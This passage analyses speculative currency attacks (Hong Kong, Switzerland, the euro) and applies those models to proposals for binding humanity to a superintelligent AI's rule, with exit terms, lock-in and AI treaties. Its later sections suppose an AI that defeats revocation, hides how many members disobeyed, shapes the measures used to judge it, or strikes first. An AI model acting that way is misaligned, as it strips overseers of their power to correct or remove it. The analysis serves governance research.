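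Traders worked out how to profit from Hong Kong's defence of its currency peg. High interest rates push share prices down, so a trader could first bet on a fall in Hong Kong shares and then sell the currency. The trader would make money on the currency if the peg broke, or on the shares if it held, because holding it required a sharp rise in interest rates.

Joseph Yam, who ran the monetary authority, later estimated that speculators had borrowed more than HK$30 billion in advance, at about HK$4 million a day in interest, and held some 80,000 contracts that paid HK$50 for every point the Hang Seng share index fell. A fall of 1,000 points would bring them HK$4 billion, enough to cover a thousand days' interest. If they could cause that fall in a hundred days, they would clear HK$3.6 billion even if the peg held.

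On 14 August 1998 the authority began buying shares. Over two weeks it spent HK$118 billion (about US$15 billion), roughly a sixth of its foreign reserves, and the index rose from 6,660 to 7,830. By Yam's figures, anyone who had held all those contracts throughout would have lost more than HK$4.5 billion. The selling stopped, the peg survived, and the government later sold most of the shares to the public at a profit.

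The government had some luck. Russia defaulted on 17 August, and hedge funds that had lost money there had to close bets elsewhere, so some of the sellers might have closed their positions anyway. Critics also complained that a government known for leaving markets alone was now propping up share prices.

These measures changed the traders' payoffs but did not make it harder for Hong Kong to leave its peg. The global game assumes that a failed attack loses money. The traders' bet on shares had made even a failed attack profitable, so the interest rate defence no longer deterred them. The authority's share purchases meant that a failed attack would lose money again.

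Hong Kong's peg had much the same legal form as Argentina's, but its government had huge reserves and almost no debt. It could also withstand a long adjustment, and the peg held through more than five years of falling consumer prices.

### Switzerland and its unlimited francs

A central bank's foreign currency reserves usually limit how long it can defend its currency, but Switzerland needed to stop the franc from rising. During the euro crisis, nervous investors bought so many francs that the currency almost reached parity with the euro in August 2011, which hurt Swiss exporters. On 6 September, the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs and would buy unlimited foreign currency to prevent it. It could technically keep that promise forever, because it would pay with francs it created itself.

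The Swiss National Bank dropped its floor under the euro on 15 January 2015. The franc briefly rose far past parity with the euro and ended the day close to it.

By then the bank held about 500 billion francs' worth of foreign currency, around three-quarters of Switzerland's annual output. Investors were buying francs because they expected the European Central Bank (ECB) to announce large bond purchases later in January, which would weaken the euro. Thomas Jordan, the Swiss bank's chairman, said afterwards that holding the floor would have taken about 100 billion francs in January alone.

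Every purchase of foreign currency increased the loss the bank would take if it abandoned the cap later. On holdings of 500 billion francs, a 10% rise in the franc causes a loss of 50 billion, which is about what the bank lost in the first half of 2015. Another 100 billion of purchases would have added 10 billion to that loss. A central bank can keep operating despite losses in its own currency, but Switzerland's cantons own much of the bank and depend on its profits, and in November 2014 the bank had already fought a referendum that would have forced it to hold more gold. If the bank expected to abandon the cap eventually, it would lose less by doing so soon.

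Nobody forced the bank to abandon the floor, so first-generation models don't explain this case. Obstfeld's model fits better, because buyers who doubted the floor made it more expensive to keep, just as sellers of the pound had done with its peg.

Three days before the exit, the bank's vice-chairman had called the floor the cornerstone of its monetary policy. This reassurance conveyed very little information, because a central bank that was about to abandon its floor could hardly have said anything else.

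Abandoning the floor did fairly little damage to Switzerland's economy. Growth slowed and prices fell, but there was no deep recession. Some of the worst losses fell on people who had trusted the floor, including currency brokers whose clients couldn't pay what they owed. Hundreds of thousands of Polish households had mortgages in francs, and the amount they owed in zlotys rose overnight.

### Pricing an exit that did not legally exist

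The euro should have been the safest case, because a member has no national currency for traders to sell and the European treaties contain no procedure for leaving the euro without leaving the European Union. Fischer had counted it among the hard pegs he expected to last.

From 2010, investors began to charge some members for the risk that they would leave anyway. Suppose they saw a 5% chance each year that Spain would go, and would repay its bonds in a new currency worth 40% less. They would then expect to lose 2% a year, and would ask for about two percentage points more interest than on a German bond. (They also feared an ordinary default, and the two are hard to tell apart in bond prices.)

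In *The Governance of a Fragile Eurozone* (2011), Paul De Grauwe asked why Spain's government paid much higher interest than Britain's, although it had less debt relative to its economy. He argued that Britain borrowed in pounds, which the Bank of England could always create, so lenders knew they would at least get their pounds back. Spain owed euros, which it couldn't create. Giving up its own currency had made exit much harder, but it had also exposed Spain to a run by its lenders.

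Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe had already modelled such a run in the work behind Kehoe's account of Mexico. Their fullest version is *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (2000). In each period, the government offers new bonds, lenders decide what to pay for them, and the government then decides whether to repay its old bonds. If it defaults, the economy suffers lasting damage and nobody will lend to the government again. Lenders therefore have to commit their money before they know whether the government will repay, and its decision depends on how much they lend.

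Suppose, as a simplified example, that a government pays 3% interest on its debt and would rather default than take more than 10% of national income out of its budget in one year.

| Debt (share of national income) | Falls due each year | Needed if lenders renew | Needed if lenders refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One-third | 0.6% | 7.3% | Repays either way |
| 60% | One-third | 1.8% | 21.8% | Repays only if lenders renew |
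| 60% | One-tenth | 1.8% | 7.8% | Repays either way |

The middle row is the crisis zone. In the last row, borrowing for longer takes the same debt out of the zone.

Lenders' fear of a panic also makes the debt harder to service before any panic happens. If lenders see a 4% chance each year of losing everything, they need about 7.3% interest instead of 3%. In the example, the government would be unable to pay even the interest once debt passed 137% of national income, compared with 333% at a 3% rate. Cole and Kehoe show that a government in the zone may decide to pay down its debt, sometimes over several years, to escape the risk of a panic.

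### The promise of 2012

In late July 2012 the Spanish government's ten-year borrowing cost passed 7.5%, and Italy's was above 6.5%. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the ECB, told investors in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. In September the ECB gave the details of its scheme, called Outright Monetary Transactions. It would buy the shorter-term bonds of a government in trouble, with no limit set in advance, provided that the government first accepted a programme of conditions from the euro area's rescue fund.

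By the end of the year Spain's ten-year rate was a little over 5% and Italy's about 4.5%, and both kept falling in 2013. No government applied to the scheme, and the ECB never bought a bond under it.

In Cole and Kehoe's model, a good promise to buy the bonds that lenders refuse should never have to be used. If the purchase is certain, the government in the middle row of the table needs only 1.8% of national income, so it repays. Lenders can see this and have no reason to refuse. Deposit insurance stops bank runs in the same way.

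De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji found support for this reading. After the announcement, interest rates fell most in the countries where they had been highest, even though government debt there kept rising. If rates had reflected only the debt, they should have gone up.

The Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, opposed the scheme, and the Bundesbank told Germany's constitutional court that nobody could say how much of a country's interest rate came from groundless fear and how much from real risk. The objection has some force. If a rich guarantor promises to buy a government's bonds, the interest rate falls whether the government is only short of cash or insolvent, so the fall doesn't show which is true. If the government is insolvent, the guarantor takes on the loss. The ECB bought no bonds under the scheme, so it never found out whether it would have lost money.

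Later events don't settle it either. Spain and Italy kept paying their debts, but from 2015 the ECB bought vast amounts of government bonds under a different programme, to raise inflation. Other things also helped in 2012, such as the euro governments' agreement that June to supervise their banks jointly. But I find it hard to explain how fast rates fell without giving fear a large role.

The ECB could also have withdrawn the promise. It depended on conditions that no government had yet accepted, and until 2016 a German court might still have barred the Bundesbank from taking part. Traders could have tested the promise, as they had tested the Bundesbank's support for weak currencies in 1992, but they never did.

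Greece's crisis in 2015 showed that a country could still come under pressure to leave the euro even though no treaty article provided for exit. The new Greek government quarrelled with its lenders, depositors withdrew their money, and at the end of June the government limited cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day. In July Germany's finance ministry circulated a paper suggesting that Greece take a "time-out" from the euro of at least five years. Greece stayed, on hard terms, but its partners had seriously discussed its departure.

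### What a higher exit cost does in the models

In the running example, the crisis zone is 5% to 10% overvaluation if the exit cost is 100, and 10% to 20% if it is 400. The table shows what the government loses in each case.

| Overvaluation | Exit cost of 100 | Exit cost of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Stays if trusted (49), leaves if attacked (100) | Stays (49) |
| 12% | Leaves (100) | Stays if trusted (144), leaves if attacked (400) |
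| 25% | Leaves (100) | Leaves (400) |

Making exit harder prevents an attack at 7%, as its supporters hope. The range in which attacks succeed has shrunk and now starts at 10% instead of 5%, so traders have no reason to attack at 7%.

At 12%, the higher exit cost makes the government worse off. It would have left at once for a loss of 100, but now it tries to keep the peg and loses 144 if people trust it and 400 if they don't. The crisis zone has moved up and widened from five percentage points to ten. At 25% the peg falls anyway, and the higher cost only quadruples the loss.

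This assumes that a harder exit changes nothing else. In Argentina and Spain it also changed how people borrowed, so doubt itself did more damage, which the model calls b. If b rises from 1 to 3 along with the higher exit cost, attacks can again succeed from 5%. The government has lost all its extra protection and still faces an exit cost of 400.

The ECB's promise reduced b, the harm done by doubt, instead of raising the exit cost. With an exit cost of 400, cutting b from 1 to 0.25 raises the point at which attacks can succeed from 10% to 16%. The Bundesbank's support for France in 1992 had a similar effect. Governments can also adopt the dollar outright, as Ecuador did in 2000, or agree in advance on the conditions under which they may leave.

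Whether a higher exit cost is worthwhile depends on the size of the shocks the country is likely to face. Suppose that traders attack half the time when an attack could succeed. Raising the exit cost from 100 to 400 then saves the government about 26 on average if the currency is 7% overvalued, but leaves it 172 worse off if the currency is 12% overvalued. Ignoring any benefit from lower inflation, the country would have to be nearly seven times as likely to face the smaller overvaluation as the larger one for the higher exit cost to be worthwhile.

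## Proposals to bind humanity to an AI's decisions, and their exit terms

Some writers on the long-run future want humanity to hand its most important decisions to a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking. This would give up far more than a currency peg, in which a government gives up control of one price. In the strongest version, people agree now that the AI's decisions will stand even when they later object.

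If people could ignore the AI whenever they liked, it would only be an adviser. A commitment to follow it constrains them only when they think it is wrong and want to overrule it, just as a currency peg constrains a government only when the government would prefer a different exchange rate.

### The case for a handoff

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AIs could make better decisions than people because developers could make them more virtuous than evolution made us, they could be far more intelligent, and they could keep up with events that move too fast for human governments.

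People could get some of these benefits by taking an AI's advice and keeping the final say. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Another problem is that people make the moral changes they mind least, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones they would most resist correcting. If a superintelligence told them to give great weight to the suffering of wild animals or conscious software, most would probably ignore it.

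The essay favours AIs that keep examining moral questions and change their values when they find good reasons, because an AI that preserved today's values would also preserve today's mistakes. The AI should follow objective moral truths if they exist, and otherwise find a compromise among the views people would hold after careful reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that even this compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future without such guidance would achieve less than a tenth of that. If so, the gain from such guidance would far outweigh the loss of control over most decisions. But these guesses depend on disputed views about how much it matters to fill space with happy minds.

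Bentham's Bulldog would hand most decisions to AIs only after strong evidence that they weren't hiding their aims, and after they had done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. The AIs would also need stable preferences and skill in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that a handoff would disenfranchise people by arguing that voters already hand power to representatives, and that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what happened further away. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and under a binding commitment they couldn't dismiss the AIs.

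The argument about ignored advice also has a weakness, because a human objection might mean either that people are resisting a moral truth or that the AI has made a mistake. Suppose people and the AI disagree a hundred times, and the AI is right 95 times. Letting it overrule them does more good than harm only if the average mistake does less than 19 times as much harm as the average correct decision does good. An irreversible mistake could easily do more harm than that.

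### The case for waiting

Many people who think about advanced AI would rather put off lasting commitments until they understand the world it creates. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) offers a reason for caution from 1990s Russia, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people knew little about shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich.

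Waiting also seems to keep more options open, because humans can hand power to AIs later but may not be able to get it back. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this makes human control safer, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. The essay still says an early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention.

Some agreements, however, only work if people make them early. The Forethought paper describes a case in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and advanced AI will soon let one of them take 10,000 and leave the other with 1. Each government cares about proportional gains, so going from 10 to 100 matters as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. If each has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give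 it 5,000.

The same assumptions give these values at other odds:

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Gamble's value to the stronger side | Gamble's value to the weaker side | Would both accept 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 80% | About 1,600 | About 6 | Yes |
| 95% | About 6,300 | About 2 | No, the stronger side refuses |

When one side has a 95% chance of winning, the two sides could still agree on an unequal split. Once that side is certain to win, it has no reason to share. The agreement is therefore useful only if it binds a government that will later want to leave. An agreement to accept an AI's ruling has the same problem if people sign it before they know whom the ruling will favour.

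The Forethought paper suggests several ways to enforce such agreements. Each country could put AI systems in charge of retaliating against a breach, even if retaliating would no longer benefit it. Each could also build systems that would harm it if it broke the agreement, or the two countries could jointly create an AI-controlled force to police them both. But neither country could easily check what the other's systems would do.

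An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But as an expiry date approached, each side might race to strengthen its position for the next negotiation, and the agreement could collapse early, much as traders attack a currency peg before the date it is known to end.

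The parties could also let a future AI model, chosen in advance, cancel the agreement if the model judged that they had been unwise to make it. The model would have to tell bad judgment from bad luck. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money, but buying the insurance wasn't a mistake. This clause gives people a way out of a bad agreement only if they trust an AI to decide when they may use it.

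### Who could end a handoff

Proposals for a handoff differ in who, if anyone, could end it.

| Exit terms | How the handoff ends | What people have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable | It doesn't | The AI having good values, or improving them later |
| Revocable by humans | People follow an agreed procedure | Their power to enforce the result and their ability to govern afterwards |
| Returned by the AI | The AI gives authority back | The AI's willingness to do so |

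Whether people could enforce a revocation depends on what they have handed over. In March 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, distinguished handing over decisions, which means letting AIs act without waiting for human approval, from handing over trust. People have handed over trust when they rely on AIs not to betray them and the AIs could.

Handing authority to AIs and losing the power to stop them don't always happen together. A company could let AIs run a department while keeping the power to shut them down, and human officials could still be signing every order when AIs were already strong enough to take over. People can enforce a right to revoke the AIs' authority only while they can still shut the AIs down. After that, even a handoff that humans could legally revoke would end only if the AIs chose to give control back.

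AIs given authority over humanity might have reasons to return it. People may hand over authority in an emergency, because rival AI projects are moving too fast for anyone to manage. If the AIs were better at negotiating than human governments, they might slow the race down and then give decisions back to people. They might also consider humans safer in some respects. A thief who stole an AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run copies of it to learn how to manipulate it, which would be much harder with a human leader. AIs with this limited role would leave the largest questions open, such as what to do with the rest of the universe, and would spend much of their time asking people what they valued.

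Returning authority to humans also requires people who can use it. The staff of parliaments and ministries could lose the skills they need even if those institutions stayed open. Reviewing an AI's plan takes less skill than making one, choosing under pressure and carrying it out. People learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it, and AIs would probably take over the hardest work first. Officials' reviews might still sound competent long after the officials could no longer do the work themselves.

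A successful handoff could make this worse. If the AIs governed well, no crisis would reveal the loss of human skill, and training humans to do the same work would look like a waste of money. Exit would then become more damaging every year without any change in the law, as it did in Argentina while dollar debts built up. A right of return is therefore of little use unless people keep practising government even while the AIs govern well.

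### How a handoff could become permanent

Human institutions change partly because leaders die, subordinates rebel, foreigners invade and new technology favours new values. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could remove most of these causes, even if it were only about as capable as people.

An institution would first need an exact record of the values it was meant to serve. Written constitutions leave gaps, but an institution could store whole AI minds and ask them about situations its founders never imagined. Keeping several copies would protect the record. If each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a given place, and errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong there is about 0.03%. The chance that at least three of five are wrong is about 0.001%.

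The institution would also need AI staff who kept its values. AIs don't age, and if experience had changed an AI's values, the institution could start up an unused copy and ask what it would do. It could also take a majority vote among many AIs with different experiences, or keep them away from arguments that might change their minds. Finally, if the institution had far more military and economic power than anyone else, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

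Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could halt economic growth and new technology if they threatened its stability. They think it more likely than not that one could last for trillions of years, unless alien civilizations interfere. Their argument assumes that developers learn how to make AIs pursue the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. They argue that people could build such an institution, but don't predict whether anyone will.

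The same methods could preserve a right to revoke a handoff for as long as the handoff lasts. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

But a handoff could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The institution might at first spend only enough on stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to make itself last for centuries. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an important feature of the future going from uncertain to nearly settled. A legal right to revoke the handoff doesn't prevent lock-in if there is almost no chance anyone will use it.

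### Exit terms in agreements to limit AI

Exit terms are more detailed in proposals for the opposite commitment, a promise by governments not to build a superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants such a halt. Under it, the United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and the halt might last for decades.

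The agreement has no end date, but a country may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in danger. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or destroy its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making more chips. If it tries to build a superintelligence after withdrawing, the remaining members may still enforce the prohibition by sabotaging its computers or, as a last resort, bombing them.

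Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers can fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's AI chips.

They are less definite about how the halt should end. They suggest waiting until researchers have a several-year record of solving AI safety problems, and until there are strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build more advanced systems. This vagueness is common in treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mostly explain how one country can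 leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke recommends a five-year limit on AI training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AIs that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke points out that, with a fixed end date, AI companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to expand.

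A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with only four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. Scher and colleagues' 12-month period gives inspectors time to remove the departing country's equipment. Finke assumes that members can't shut down one another's chips, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

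If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. International law generally doesn't let a country leave a treaty that has no such clause, but all the parties can agree to end the treaty, and an unforeseen and fundamental change in circumstances can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the members would probably count as such a change. As with the euro, leaving out an exit clause wouldn't convince everyone that exit was impossible.

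### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can drop its own promises without asking anybody. The AI company Anthropic adopted its first safety policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reprints the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that promise from a new version of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) described as a "voluntary framework". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". One critic,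 commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. The company can still choose to slow down, and Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that on 30 November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would try out a 14-day wait before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. But competitors deciding whether to slow down too can't count on Anthropic to make the same choice next time.

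## What the models predict for a revocable commitment to AI rule

Suppose most of the world's governments agree to let a superintelligent AI overrule them, but keep a lawful procedure for taking that authority back. Like a government with a currency peg, they have made a promise everyone knows they can abandon. Models of currency attacks should therefore give some idea of when the promise would last.

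Nobody seems to have published an analysis that applies models of speculative attacks to a revocable commitment to AI rule. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) comes closest. It examines an AI with authority over a limited field, where human institutions could suspend or dissolve that authority and would have to renew it at regular intervals. But Rost works from political theory and doesn't use models of currency attacks. Any prediction about attacks on AI rule is therefore an inference from models that economists built for other purposes, and there is no direct evidence to test it.

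### Who would attack, and how

In a currency crisis, a government promises to maintain an exchange rate and traders attack that promise. Under AI rule, the same governments could both make the commitment and attack it. This is closer to a bank run, where the depositors who fund the bank can also make it fail by withdrawing their money.

The most likely attackers are those who would gain most if the commitment lapsed. They might include a country with strong AI developers of its own, a company that the AI had kept out of a profitable technology, or a political faction that had lost an important ruling. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the most stable agreement on AI is the one where being the first to break it adds least to a country's chance of winning the race that follows.

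| Currency peg | Revocable AI rule |
|---|---|
| Overvaluation | How far the AI's rulings are from what governments would choose |
| Short selling | Building independent AI or military capacity, or withholding compliance |
| Interest on the borrowed currency | The cost of that capacity, and any penalty for having it |
| Strength of the peg, θ | The share of members whose refusal would end AI rule |
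| Exit cost | Losing the AI's services, breaking treaties, and governing without practice |

A secret data centre works much like a short sale, because it costs money while AI rule lasts and becomes very valuable if AI rule ends. A government could also hedge more cheaply by delaying something it had agreed to do, such as disbanding its army.

Each hedge makes keeping the commitment worse for everyone else. Suppose ten countries agree to close their own AI projects. If one of them secretly keeps its project, the other nine will be at its mercy should AI rule end. If five keep theirs, each country that complies has five such rivals to fear and much more reason to hedge too. The AI would also have to inspect everyone more closely, which even loyal members would resent. These harms correspond to b in the models of currency crises, the harm that expected devaluation does to a government.

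The exit cost would probably grow over time, as countries came to depend on the AI.

### What each model predicts

Obstfeld argued in 1994 that a shift in expectations "can turn a fairly credible exchange-rate peg into a fragile one". The same could happen to a commitment to obey a sound AI. In the running example, a peg overvalued by 7% lasts if people trust it and falls if they don't. Likewise, a government that moderately disliked the AI's rulings might put up with them as long as it expected other governments to do so, and leave if it expected them to leave, even though the AI would govern equally well in both cases.

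Krugman's account predicts that opponents will test the commitment when conditions get worse or when they are unsure how much its defenders will bear. Conditions could worsen if the AI's rulings moved further from what people wanted. Opponents who saw this coming would attack as soon as they could win, as traders attack a doomed currency peg.

If leaving becomes harder every year, they might also attack early, even if the AI has governed well so far, because people who expect to want to leave later have to act while they still can. Currency traders don't have this reason to attack early. Coups give the idea some support. In the data Baker and colleagues use, political systems were on average less than six years old when a coup succeeded, compared with about 17 in years without a coup. Some of the difference arises because weak systems collapse before they grow old.

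Doubts about resolve would be hard to settle for long. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. One difficulty they identify is that intentions change, because new people take office or power changes the people who have it. A new version of a ruling AI would raise the same doubt. Even if the old version had stood firm when members tested it, they would know less about how the new one would respond. Tests should therefore be more likely after the AI's developers replace it, or after elections in large member countries.

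Morris and Shin's work suggests that public events would coordinate the defections. If engineers in several countries privately notice a serious mistake by the AI, each government has a reason to worry, but if the AI makes the same mistake on live television, each government also knows that all the others have seen it. An open refusal by a powerful country would have a similar effect, and so would a vote on renewing the AI's authority, because everyone would know its date in advance. Angeletos and colleagues add that attacks can snowball if people can see roughly how many others joined earlier ones. An AI that wanted to avoid a run would then have a reason to hide how many members had disobeyed it.

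### The price of a failed test

In the simple global game, the threshold below which a peg falls is 1 − c. In the version for coups, c is the loss from joining a failed attempt, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from joining a successful one.

Suppose that AI rule ends if members with 60% of the world's power refuse to obey, so θ is 0.6. A member that joins a successful revocation gains 4, and one that joins a failed attempt loses 1. Then c is 1 / (4 + 1), or 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. Because θ is below the threshold, AI rule falls, although it would have survived if nobody had tried to revoke it. If the penalty for a failed attempt rises from 1 to 4, c becomes 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.5, and AI rule survives.

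Members would gain more from revocation if the AI governed badly. The next table gives the threshold for different penalties and different qualities of government.

| Loss from a failed test | AI governs fairly well (gain 4) | AI governs badly (gain 16) | AI governs disastrously (gain 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 76 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

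With θ at 0.6, a penalty of 1 lets members bring down even an AI that governs fairly well. A penalty of 4 protects that AI but not one that governs badly, and at 16 members can bring down only a disastrous AI. At 76, they don't revolt even against a disastrous one. Raising the penalty for a failed test therefore helps up to a point, after which it mostly protects AIs that people ought to remove.

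These figures assume that every member has the same stakes and a fairly accurate private view of the AI's strength. A new or higher penalty could also encourage the attack it was meant to prevent, if members read it as a sign of fear. Angeletos and colleagues found the same problem with interest rates, whose effect depends on how traders choose to interpret them. Baker and colleagues found that weaker governments tended to have more safeguards against coups, perhaps because governments adopt them when they feel threatened.

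### Where the comparison breaks down

Betting against AI rule is harder than betting against a currency, which a trader can do within minutes and undo within days. It requires independent capacity, which takes months or years to build, costs billions, and is hard to hide. Hedges would therefore build up slowly, and the AI or other members might notice them before an attack began.

A collapse of AI rule also would not bring a sure profit, whereas the pound's collapse did for traders who had sold it. A country that helped to end AI rule might find itself in a dangerous race to build a replacement. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that nobody raced and races only for fear that the other will. It concludes that a treaty against building superintelligence would probably need little enforcement. If the race is a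 trust dilemma, countries would not attack AI rule out of greed, but they might still do so out of fear. A trust dilemma has two stable outcomes, as Obstfeld's game does when reserves are 10, so a panic is still possible.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) works out when the leading country would rather keep to a moratorium on superintelligence than race. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning if both sides behave alike, and racing alone triples its odds, which raises the chance to about 82%. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If a country that wins by racing has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the leader keeps to the moratorium as long as a disaster would be at least 0.33 worse for it than losing. If the chance of disaster is only 5%, the disaster would have to be more than 4.3 worse than losing.

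A ruling AI that taught its members how to build other AIs safely would also make it safer for them to break away.

Coups show that people attempt risky takeovers without a liquid market or a sure profit. Baker and colleagues' data include 839 cases in which a country had at least one coup attempt in a given year. They class 198 of these as narrow conspiracies, all of which failed, and 82 as attempts with broad support, of which 71 succeeded. The failure of all 198 may partly reflect how the cases were classified, since some plots may have looked like conspiracies because officials stopped them early. Still, the pattern fits a model in which success depends on how many people join.

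A superintelligent ruler would be a much tougher opponent than a central bank. It might find hidden data centres and make punishment nearly certain, which would deter most attackers. It could outlast the rest, since it faces no election and has no mortgage holders to protect. It could also strike first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes countries threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects with cyberattacks, by tampering with the models, or by destroying data centres, and a superintelligence could probably do all of this better than any country. It might not need force, since nobody would join an attack if it persuaded each government that the others would stay.

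But an AI that can defeat every attempt at revocation, including lawful ones, has made the commitment irrevocable in practice. Rost points out that a formal power to override an AI is not enough if people can't use it in practice. The currency models therefore apply only while people could still revoke the commitment, which may be a short period at the start.

A single attempt to remove a superintelligence might also be final. The traders who failed to break the Swedish krona in September 1992 came back in November, and in the model of repeated attacks a failed attacker likewise loses only the cost of the attack and can try again. People who failed to remove a superintelligence might lose the means to try again, and people who succeeded might be unable to restore its rule if they regretted it. Small attacks to learn about the AI's resolve would then make little sense. Opponents would do better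 to gather information quietly and attack once with full force, so a long calm would be weak evidence that members were content.

Finally, the AI might leave first. In 1978 the Bundesbank privately secured the option to stop supporting other currencies, and it used that option in 1992. An AI might likewise decide that people should govern themselves, or the company that ran it might switch it off. If members didn't know what would make it leave, even a passing remark by the AI about giving up its authority could start a run.

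### When revocation is the right outcome

Preventing attacks is only worthwhile if the commitment is worth keeping. If the AI governs badly, revocation is a safeguard, and a successful attack benefits almost everyone. Britain's government fought to stay in the ERM, and the British economy did well after that effort failed.

Some political theories value the ability to end AI rule even if nobody ever uses it. Rost discusses the idea that a ruler is like a trustee, who may act without asking permission but whose authority must remain revocable. Republican theorists go further and hold that people are unfree whenever someone outside their control could interfere in their lives. On this view, even a perfectly kind AI would dominate people who had no way to contest its decisions.

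Whether the exit is worth keeping depends on how often people would use it wrongly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI governs badly. Relative to human government, permanent bad AI government is 100 worse, good AI government is 30 better, and revocation causes a loss of 20 in either case. Removing a bad AI therefore avoids a net loss of 80, while removing a good one loses 50. If people would remove a bad AI 90% of the time, the exit prevents an average loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × 80, or 7.2. It is then worth keeping unless people would remove a good AI more than 16% of the time. If they would remove a bad AI only 30% of the time, the threshold falls to about 5%.

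People might find it very hard to tell a good AI from a bad one. Legislators can judge a central bank by whether it meets its inflation target, but Rost warns that a superintelligence could foresee which measures people would use to judge it and influence the results. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about. The gain from revocation in the table of thresholds is what members believe they would gain, so a bad AI that manages its reputation well belongs in the first column, and a good one that has to make unpopular decisions may end up in the second.

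People's ability to act without the AI is the hardest part of the problem, because they need it to revoke AI rule and could also use it to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that countries could dismantle data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922, so that a country that broke an agreement would take longer to build a dangerous AI. Under AI rule, dismantling them would make a panic less likely, because nobody could gain much by leaving first. But a population that has given up its own computers, weapons and trained officials can't force an AI to accept the loss of its authority.

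### Promises between systems that can read each other

AI systems might be able to make promises in ways that governments can't, because one program can sometimes read another's code, while a government can't directly check what another government intends to do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that reading each other's code can lead programs to self-fulfilling outcomes that most people guess wrongly.

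A trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. A suspicious program defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Both search every proof up to some very large length.

Two trusting programs defect against each other, even though neither is designed to favor defection. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. If there were a short enough proof that both programs defect, each would find it and defect, which would make the statement true. The theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists, and the programs find it.

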